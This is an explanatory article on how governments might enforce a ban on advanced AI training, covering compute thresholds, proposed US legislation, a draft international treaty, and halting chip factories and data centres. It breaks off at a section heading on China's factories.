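# Enforcing a ban on advanced AI training by closing chip factories and data centres

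## What a training ban would have to stop

A ban on advanced AI training would be a law against training any artificial intelligence (AI) system with more than a set amount of computation. Campaigners, a number of researchers and some members of the US Congress want such a law, mostly because they fear that systems more capable than people would escape human control. Training the most advanced systems takes thousands of specialised chips, nearly all of which are made in a handful of factories and used in very large buildings that consume as much electricity as a small city. Some supporters of a ban therefore argue that governments could enforce it by halting the factories and closing or emptying the buildings.

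*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that the concentration of hardware makes a halt "easier than one might expect". If Anyone Builds It published the page to accompany a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that campaigns for a halt. The page describes its policy measures as first-draft ideas, and its writers disclaim any expertise in international law. Barnett (2026), from the same institute, is less reassuring in *The Closing Window*, which discusses how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Both works come from people who want a halt to remain possible, so their estimates of how easy it would be need checking against what happened when governments tried comparable things.

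### Training, inference and the size of a run

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the weights to improve the prediction slightly, and repeats this across trillions of words. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

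Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells, while a few can run the finished model, according to Barnett. He also puts the weights of the largest freely downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Proposals for a ban therefore target training, because a government that waits until a dangerous model exists has to look for copies of a file and for every small machine that could run it.

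Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Nvidia's H100, a chip that cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic common in training, and in a large run it achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. One H100 would therefore need some 1,600 years to train GPT-4. Ten thousand of them would need about two months. (Analysts often count other chips in H100-equivalents, so that a chip with twice the computing power counts as two.)

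The chips used in a training run can share the work only if they exchange results constantly over very fast connections. A group of chips linked closely enough to do this is called a cluster. The size of the cluster determines how long a run takes. A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a law forbids training or requires approval, and it applies to the total computation used in a run, however long it takes.

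The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now before Congress, would write a computation threshold into law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally treats a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that number every year. GPT-4, now an old model, took twice that many. Until the department had its staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold. The bill would permanently prohibit "superintelligence", which it defines by capability instead of computation, as AI that surpasses people across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

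A fixed threshold becomes less effective over time because algorithmic progress (better methods) lowers the computation needed for a given capability. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. A system that took 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years at the low estimate and fewer than 30 at the high one. The range is too wide to predict how long a given threshold would remain useful, and Barnett concludes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on AI research as well. Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

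### From the factory to the power line

AI chips are made with lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. According to If Anyone Builds It, each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Chip factories, called fabs, use these machines to make processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates that work. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep a processor busy. This memory also has few suppliers.

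A processor and its memory are of little use for training without each other. A packaging plant mounts them side by side on a common base to make the finished AI chip. Manufacturers then build several chips, commonly eight, into a server, a computer with its own cooling and network connections. Data centre operators install the servers in racks and link them into clusters.

The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Since each chip draws about as much power as an average American home, a site of that size needs heavy transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A state that hid one inside a mountain would still have to power it. If Anyone Builds It estimates that diesel generators would burn roughly one tank truck of fuel a day to run 10,000 advanced chips, and twenty to run 200,000. It therefore describes finding and monitoring every relevant data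 centre as "quite possible" for states, so long as a cutting-edge system takes more than 100,000 chips to train.

Ten thousand H100s, the one-truck case, would reach the House bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. The easiest sites to see are those that train the largest models, but a ban with a cautiously low threshold would also have to cover much smaller sites.

### What "shutting down" can mean

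"Shutting down AI development" can mean any of three measures, which would leave very different amounts of computing in operation.

Governments could stop the production of new AI chips, but chips already installed would keep working until they wore out. By the arithmetic above, a company with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations about every three days without buying another chip, so a halt in production alone would not enforce a threshold of that size. It would cap the world's stock of AI chips, so anyone who wanted a larger cluster would have to gather existing chips from elsewhere. The case for halting production is practical. Barnett judges that new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold, and *If Anyone Builds It* expects that factories could keep making phone processors and other ordinary chips under inspection.

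A moratorium on new data centres acts later in the supply chain. Sanders and other lawmakers proposed one earlier in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Existing data centres would continue both training and inference. Factories would keep shipping chips, and owners could replace old chips with better ones in the same building, so computing power could keep rising until power supply or cooling limited it. A company could also build data centres in a country without a moratorium.

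Only action against installed chips can stop a training run that is already under way. The milder option is for the state to move AI chips into a small number of data centres that inspectors can watch, known as consolidation, and to allow inference there but forbid large training runs. With today's chips, inspectors would have to take measurements inside the building, because remote checks would probably require new chips with verification built in. If rival states did not trust those measurements, they could turn to what Barnett describes as a last resort, in which each side powers off or disconnects its chips and lets the other's inspectors confirm it. Full disconnection is the most certain of the measures but by far the most expensive, because it ends inference as well as training, and with it every service that businesses and the public run on those chips.

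The Sanders–Casar bill would let a new department order a dangerous AI system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. This power is narrower than closing a data centre, because the order would apply to a particular system and the data centre housing it could stay open.

Even if the authorities switched off every data centre they know about, hidden clusters would keep running, and so would copies of finished models on small machines elsewhere. A switched-off data centre that still has its chips needs only electricity and staff to start again.

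### Four questions about enforcement

Whether a government could carry out any of this depends on whether it can find the sites and close them, whether the people who must act will comply, and whether the sites stay closed.

Everyone in the industry knows where the leading chip factories are. A ban with a low threshold also depends on finding clusters of 10,000 chips that somebody has reason to hide, which is harder. Closing a site requires both legal authority and a practical means, such as control of the electricity supply or the entrance. A government may have both at home but neither abroad, where it would have to rely on persuasion, economic pressure or force.

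Carrying out a closure order requires compliance from the engineers who operate the plant, the electricity company, local officials whose budgets depend on the site, judges, police and perhaps soldiers. Any of them can refuse or delay. Whole governments can refuse too. Barnett thinks a few such states might be manageable through pressure or the threat of force, but that a ban would be unworkable if they held enough untracked hardware.

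Duration is the hardest of the four to judge in advance. AI chips are valuable and portable, so their owners have good reason to move them or wait the ban out, while algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips needed for a forbidden run. A country that restrains itself alone also risks falling behind its rivals. Barnett infers that almost any sustained restraint would require international verification, so whether a closure lasts also depends on other countries.

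### Where governments stand in December 2026

Much of the recent pressure on governments has come from people who ask for less than a ban. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow down. On 30 November he announced in an essay that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, but he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further, but it has not left committee. Sanders intends to revive it in January, when a new Congress meets. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describes an incoming Democratic majority, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

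No state appears to have banned advanced training, and neither the United States nor China has moved towards doing so. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes regulation that would "stifle" the technology, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. A day later he announced that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would set "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details. In the same appearance he urged American communities not to shut data centres off, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His administration relies on a voluntary accord with six companies, which agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.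 China's foreign ministry responded to the September calls for a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering", in the words of Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Xi has since told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At a forum in Hong Kong in December, however, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", though he was not speaking for the government. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* also notes that China has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law.

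## The draft treaty to halt large training runs

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued bluntly for closure in a 2023 essay for TIME. An open letter had just proposed a six-month moratorium, which he thought was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down all large clusters and track every graphics processor sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, other states should be willing to bomb the cluster. He would have considered one exemption, for systems trained solely on problems in biology and never on text from the internet, but he was ready to drop it if it complicated matters.

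The essay gave no figure for the cap and did not explain who would find the clusters. In November 2025, four researchers at his institute supplied those details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so they would halt progress well short of it. They describe their numerical limits as best guesses.

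The draft treaty is milder than the essay in that most large data centres would stay open. Owners could keep running existing models under inspection, and military or intelligence sites might receive lighter inspections than commercial ones. Closure would be the fallback for sites that inspectors cannot check.

### What the articles would forbid

Article IV would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to show inspectors the code and data, estimate the total computation, and get written approval from American and Chinese officials present in the data centre. Either country's officials could refuse. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. The technical body could also make exceptions,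 even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

Existing models needed a separate rule. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits further training of any one of them to 10²³ FLOP, which would rule out large modifications.

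Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on computation unless they know where the chips are, so Article V also limits hardware. Any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two ordinary AI servers. A third server in the same building would break the rule even if it were not connected to the others, because the draft counts all chips in one place as a cluster. The draft also limits the total memory of an unmonitored set, to make it harder to combine many small sets into one large run.

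The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for a ban. They accept that somebody with 16 undeclared chips could therefore pass the approval threshold unnoticed.

Article VI covers new chips. Inspectors would track them from the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, through packaging and assembly, until operators installed them in a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Other factories could continue, but the treaty's governing council could cap their yearly output to prevent any country from stockpiling chips.

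Algorithmic progress would gradually undo these limits on chips, and it sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Article VIII therefore restricts research into more efficient general-purpose training, into training spread over many sites, and into better AI chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which takes the draft as its model, treats these restrictions as one of the agreement's two main pillars but leaves open exactly which research a halt should forbid.

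### Powering off, and who could order it

Under Article VII, inspectors would check continuously that chips were running finished models and not training new ones. They could use cameras, measurements of electricity and network traffic, and repeat runs of an operator's declared work. If the technical body decided these checks were not good enough, the operator would have to power off the chips, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

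How often this would happen depends on verification methods that are still immature. One of the simpler ideas is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would hinder training more than inference because training needs far more communication between chips. That difference is shrinking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites Google DeepMind research in which a large training run achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the communication capacity previously required. Slow cables would then give inspectors much less assurance. Tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chip would be better, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop. Until then, they think, a site would probably need permanent on-site inspectors or have to be switched off.

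The draft is weakest on who can order a closure. Its governing Executive Council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and each could veto any decision of the technical body. Read literally, this lets either government block an order to power off a data centre on its own territory. Inspections of suspected secret sites require the council's consensus, so either government could also refuse those on its territory. Each could still watch the other with its own satellites and intelligence services, and the draft forbids deliberate concealment from them. But closure in the two countries that matter most would continue to depend on the consent of the government concerned.

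If the chips are left in working order, a government could expel the inspectors and finish a forbidden run before other countries had agreed on a response. By the draft's calculations, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and match the training of GPT-4 in little more than two days. A run large enough to produce something dangerous might take much longer, but nobody knows how large that is. Scher and colleagues recognise this risk, and estimate that if states decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against decommissioning because it would eliminate valuable AI services and because they are optimistic about verification.

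### Collecting the chips

National authorities would do most of the searching for chips, and foreign inspectors would check their work. Owners would have to declare every cluster above the limit. Officials would then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies, interview the technicians who build and run data centres, and visit places with unusually high electricity use. The appendix on locating chips suggests inspecting all aluminium smelters in case somebody has secretly converted one into a data centre. Satellites and power records are of little help in finding small clusters, so for these the appendix relies more on undercover purchases and on payments to owners who come forward.

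Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally stay in place and under private ownership once inspectors had installed inspection equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a secured facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Every transfer would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until their destruction was certified.

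The table compares the time a cluster would need to carry out a forbidden training run with the date by which the authorities are supposed to be monitoring the cluster. The dates and the times for 10²⁴ FLOP come from Scher and colleagues, and the times for 10²⁵ FLOP are ten times as long. Training is about two and a half times faster here than in the earlier estimates for H100s, because the draft treaty's figures are based on less precise arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast, and slightly better use of the hardware.

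| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Monitored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | Year 2 |

Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because a few very large sites hold most of the world's AI computing power, so the authorities could be monitoring most of it within days. However, the draft's estimate of this speed relies on a statistical curve fitted to data on AI supercomputers, which are likely to omit deliberately hidden clusters.

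The timetable also conflicts with the treaty text. Article V gives governments 120 days to locate, list and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, whereas the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100. Staged deadlines are mentioned as an alternative in the commentary on Article V, with the caution that they would give states more opportunity to hide chips. A real treaty would have to use one schedule or the other, and the slower one looks more realistic because, according to the commentary, finding clusters is expected to become quite difficult below about 100 chips.

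The work also has to start before "Day 1." By then, according to the appendix, governments should already know the location of every cluster above 1,000 chips within their borders, have trained the necessary staff, and have prepared secure buildings for chips that have to move. Another appendix offers a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, for how the world might get that far. The United States and China begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI. They then exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems and notify each other of major training runs. Next they negotiate limits and test methods of verification, and the treaty takes effect in the fourth stage. The scenario has no dates. If the earlier stages took five years, developers would have better chips and methods by the time the treaty took effect, and the authorities would have many more clusters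 to find.

### How low to set the limit

Other proposals are less strict. The Sanders–Casar bill generally uses 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose paper describes how governments could build a "pause button" for AI training, note that proposals often use the same number as an initial ceiling, alongside a limit on cluster capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed. In those proposals, exceeding either figure would bring closer scrutiny, whereas the draft prohibits training runs above its limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't commit to a number themselves. They suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, lowering it when a model matches earlier performance with less computation.

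A tenfold lower limit mainly gains time. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three each year, which is the low estimate the draft uses, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve in about two years what takes 10²⁵ today. At the highest estimate Barnett cites, a factor of 60 each year, the extra margin lasts about seven months. A lower limit also leaves more room for error about where the danger begins, which is the reason Scher and colleagues give for being conservative.

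A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP requires enforcement to reach much smaller owners than a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would. On the draft's assumptions, the higher limit would allow unmonitored clusters of 160 H100s with the same two-year safety margin that 16 provide under the lower one. That could spare many university groups and small companies, and inspectors would not have to search for clusters of a size that the draft's commentary regards as hard to find. The chip threshold and the training limit are linked, so a government that adopted 10²⁴ FLOP without the 16-chip rule would leave a large gap in its law.

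A lower limit also outlaws more of the industry's ordinary work. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

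Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the world would forgo useful new AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Central control of AI hardware and the tracking of researchers could also help an authoritarian government. They consider this risk smaller than that of letting a private company build superintelligence, which might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This comparison will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is realistic in the near future.

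### Whether everyone else would follow

The largest political assumption in the draft is that once the United States and China agree, nearly all other states will join, and the coalition can restrain the few that do not. The draft also assumes that the two countries would agree. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will did not exist in 2025. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger, but the draft offers no evidence that this is happening.

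If they did agree, many other countries would probably follow. Members could buy AI chips and run them under inspection, while sellers in member states would normally have to refuse to sell to non-members. A country that imports all its chips and has no serious prospect of building its own would gain little by staying out, especially if the coalition added sanctions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, shows that an unequal bargain can attract almost every country if the great powers support it.

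India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. Four exceptions is a fairly good record for arms control, but it would be a disaster for a ban on superintelligence if, as Scher and colleagues hold, a single one built anywhere would threaten everyone. The states most likely to hold out are also those least vulnerable to pressure. According to the draft, countries with substantial military and economic resources will join only if it suits their interests. The draft authorises force as a last resort, but that threat is much weaker against a country with nuclear weapons.

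The terms might discourage such countries from joining. The two council members alone could amend the treaty, by agreeing between themselves. Other members could only make recommendations, which the council could ignore. American and Chinese officials would also have to approve every medium-sized training run in, say, France or India. The draft allows the council to expand, and offering seats to the most important hold-outs would be an obvious concession. But each new council member would gain a veto over inspections and power-off orders, including those on its own territory.

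The two leaders also do not control the whole supply of chips, which depends partly on the Netherlands and on Taiwan, whose status China disputes. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it. Taiwan already does something similar with nuclear safeguards and allows international inspectors into its facilities. This precedent is sensible, but Taiwan has far more at stake in chips than in nuclear power, and it would be accepting rules written partly by China.

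The draft estimates that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause without wider enforcement, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. An embargo on new chips may be too slow to prevent this, since installed chips typically remain in use for several years. To succeed, the coalition would have to either persuade the next most capable countries to join quickly or take away their chips.

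Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, described in 2026 how the assumption could fail. Advanced AI development could spread to more countries, each of which would want something in return for cooperating. States could become less clearly aligned with either power, so that neither could bring its allies into the agreement. Governments that saw a ban coming might stockpile chips, and a war between the United States and China would rule out joint inspections. He notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is already growing rapidly, although most of the world's chips are still in American data centres. The assumption is therefore most plausible for states that depend on imported chips and on one of the two powers for their security. It is weak for nuclear-armed states with their own engineers, and it does not cover a change of mind in Washington or Beijing.

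The draft treaty is meant to deter withdrawal. A state that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not deter North Korea in a comparable situation. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would also have little reason to give up this hardware before it left.

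*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper from outside the institute, suggests that the agreement would become harder to maintain even if both powers entered it sincerely. It models a pause between a leading country and a follower, in which either can make secret advances and monitoring costs money. As the stock of computing power grows during the pause, a cheat needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side has less time to respond. In the paper's worked example, cooperation can be sustained for just under 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how long a real agreement would last, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could continue for decades. Their best protection is the council's power to cap chip production, but the draft does not require the council to use it.

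## Stopping production at the chip factories

Halting chip production is probably the easiest part of a ban to carry out, because the factories that matter are few and well known. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked where enforcement would break down as dangerous training runs came to need fewer chips. They conclude that governments could halt production today, and that the search for hidden clusters would fail first. Both write for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that warns about threats to humanity. They consider only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which make up most of the difficulty of closing a factory.

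### Who makes the chips, and where

The supply chain depends on a few companies. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and does most of their packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative for packaging at comparable scale or yield (the proportion of chips that work). Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory.

| Product | Main suppliers | Where they make it | Who could order a halt |
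|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Netherlands | Netherlands |
| Processors | TSMC, 72.5% of all contract chipmaking | Mostly Taiwan, some in Arizona | Taiwan, United States |
| Packaging for AI chips | Mostly TSMC | Mostly Taiwan | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Mostly South Korea; Micron in several countries | South Korea, United States, Micron's host countries |

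The shares are for the second quarter of 2026. TSMC's figure comes from the market researcher TrendForce, as reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). It covers every kind of chip that factories make to other companies' designs, including cheap ones for televisions, so it understates TSMC's share of AI chips. The memory shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) and add up to 101% because of rounding.

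The AI boom has made the processor market more concentrated, with TSMC's share of contract chipmaking rising from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). TSMC's technical lead looks less secure. Intel and Samsung both brought "2-nanometre" chips, the newest generation, to market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) did not expect TSMC's first such device until the third. If Taiwan halted production alone, TSMC's customers would take their designs to Intel and Samsung, so a halt would have to include both companies from the start, even though their combined capacity is far smaller than TSMC's.

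### The proposal to dismantle the supply chain

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher David Krueger goes well beyond a halt and proposes that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. He wrote the piece during a month of daily blogging, and it is more an outline than a plan.

Krueger argues that if dangerous AI becomes cheap to build, governments will have to either watch everyone closely or accept that somebody may use it to kill on a huge scale. He argues that removing the hardware would avoid both outcomes. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who handed over unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. They might also monitor former employees of the industry to make sure none set up a factory elsewhere. He thinks an international agreement with verification would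 make the result last, and that the United States is the main obstacle to such an agreement.

The generous price for surrendered chips would work only after production had stopped. If governments announced it earlier, speculators would have a reason to buy new chips and hide them until the scheme opened.

Krueger says it would be "easy enough" to close the factories if governments wanted to, since the main parts of the supply chain are in the United States or allied territory. He names Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany, where Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines. He leaves out South Korea, whose two memory makers sell most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. But he warns that the technology spreads and the stock of chips grows, so any attempt to remove them "is bound to miss something", and will miss more the later it starts.

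### How a halt would work at each company

Taiwan's government could forbid TSMC to make AI chips but let it keep making phone processors on the same machines, because the company makes chips to its customers' designs. Inspectors would have to see which designs were in production. They could also check the packaging plants for stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which phone processors do not need. The US government would have to order the halt at TSMC's Arizona plant, because Taiwan has no authority there.

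The memory makers could switch to other products. SK Hynix did so in 2026 for commercial reasons, after technical problems delayed customers' approval of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports TrendForce's finding that the company moved some capacity to ordinary memory for servers and low-power devices. Outsiders might use export data to check whether production of high-bandwidth memory had stopped. The same article describes how analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimated each Korean company's sales of this memory from the exports of the provinces where it makes or packages its products, and concluded that Samsung had probably overtaken SK Hynix in the third quarter. Customs figures would readily show that a factory was still producing at full scale for export, but they would not reveal a small diversion.

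Control through ASML would be much blunter. Its machines print phone processors as well as AI chips, so stopping one stops production of both. The Dutch government already decides where ASML may sell. It prohibits sales of EUV machines to China and in 2024, at American request, began to stop exports of the next most advanced type. Cutting off TSMC, ASML's largest EUV customer, would be a much bigger step than keeping machines from a rival, and would probably need new law as well as Taiwan's agreement.

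Besides refusing new sales, ASML may be able to disable machines it has already sold. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the company could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan. According to the Bangkok Post's version, *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, ASML reassured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines off after the government asked about the danger of a Chinese invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry all declined to comment. Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same anonymous sources. The Register wrote that it was unclear how ASML could do this, and ASML confirmed to The Register only that the machines need a lot of maintenance.

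That need for maintenance is better established than the remote shut-off and might be enough by itself to stop production. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. TSMC does some routine servicing itself, which might keep a machine going for a while, but TSMC would still run out of parts. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invader would find the factory "non-operable".

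*Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, claims too much when it argues that, because the machines have remote switches, "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". Even if the report is accurate, disabling a lithography machine prevents the production of new chips but does nothing to the millions already in data centres. The switches also work only on EUV machines, none of which ASML may sell to China. The Netherlands could therefore do far more harm to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States than to Chinese ones.

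### What a halt leaves behind

If every factory stopped making AI chips tomorrow, the existing chips would still work. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If a fixed fraction *f* of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the fraction still working after *t* years is (1 − *f*)^*t*. The failure rates in the table are assumptions, and the real rate would depend on how hard owners ran the chips and how well they maintained them.

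| Chips failing each year | Time until half are left | Chips left after 5 years | Training capacity after 5 years, with better methods (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 15.6 million | 190 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 11.9 million | 140 |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 6.6 million | 80 |

The last column combines the loss of chips with algorithmic progress at the low estimate used earlier, which is a factor of three each year, or 243 over five years. Even if a fifth of the chips failed each year, the world could do 80 times as much useful training after five years as at the start. Two-thirds of the chips would have to fail each year to cancel out that progress.

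These figures probably overstate how much capacity would survive a real ban. Researchers need chips for experiments, so methods might improve more slowly once the supply stopped, and a ban could also restrict the research directly. Even so, at a failure rate of 10 per cent, nearly 12 million chips would be left after five years, and the largest training runs use about 100,000. If production stopped, chip failures alone would take many years to prevent large training runs.

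Stopping production is valuable mainly because it limits the number of chips the authorities have to find. While factories keep shipping chips, inspectors have to follow each one to its destination, as the draft treaty would require, and any that go missing add to the number they must find. Once production stops, no new chip can replace one that the authorities have collected. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if no new chips can reach unmonitored sites, the authorities need to search for hidden clusters only when the agreement begins.

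### Phones, cars and hospitals

Critics make a strong objection to closing whole plants, which is that the factories that make AI chips also make other chips that modern life depends on. In the second quarter of 2026, orders for AI servers filled TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre production lines, while Apple, another large customer, was building up stock for new iPhones. Krueger thinks that consumers would lose little except AI if governments reversed a decade of progress in AI hardware, because phones and laptops have barely improved lately. But people still need to replace broken phones, and closed factories could not make even last year's processors for the replacements.

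A halt limited to AI chips might help buyers of ordinary electronics. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have cut supplies of older and specialised memory to serve AI data centres, according to industry observers in UDN's *集邦：本季DRAM合約價看增 南亞科、華邦、力積電等市占同步向上*. Demand for smartphones and cheap PCs is shrinking as components become more expensive, according to TrendForce in UDN's *集邦：第3季全球前五大NAND品牌營收季增25.2% Kioxia重回第三名* (2026). If memory makers could no longer sell to AI companies, they would return some of that capacity to other products, and prices would probably fall.

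Cars and medical equipment rely mainly on older types of chip, which a narrow halt would not have to include. Medical research is more at risk because it increasingly uses AI, and some scientists also run other calculations on AI chips. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions physics and weather simulations, but infers from Nvidia's revenue that the vast majority of the chips' use is for AI. A ban could reserve existing chips for medical and scientific work, but could not supply more.

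### What Taiwan and South Korea would lose

TSMC accounts for more than 40 per cent of the weight of Taiwan's main stock index, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia fallout hastens global investor exodus from TSMC shares* (2026). TSMC's sales in the second quarter were $40.2 billion, an annual rate of about $160 billion. Even a narrow halt would remove much of the growth that investors are paying for, and the buyout Krueger suggests would be one of the largest in history if it covered the whole company. Money also wouldn't solve Taiwan's security problem. Many Taiwanese hope that other countries will defend the island, partly to protect their supply of chips, so the government would want something in return for agreeing to halt production of the most valuable ones.

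South Korea could bear a narrow halt more easily than its place in the supply chain suggests. TrendForce puts third-quarter revenue from DRAM, the broad class of memory that includes the high-bandwidth kind, at $72.8 billion for Samsung and $55.3 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein's estimates for high-bandwidth memory alone are $8.7 billion and $7.6 billion, together about an eighth of the two companies' DRAM revenue. The loss would be larger than that, because AI servers also use a lot of ordinary memory and have helped push up its price. Still, the companies would keep most of their products and could reuse many of their production lines.

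Neither country is likely to accept such losses while the United States expands its own industry. TSMC was due to break ground on an extension of its Arizona plant on 4 December, and President Trump planned to attend.

### China's own factories
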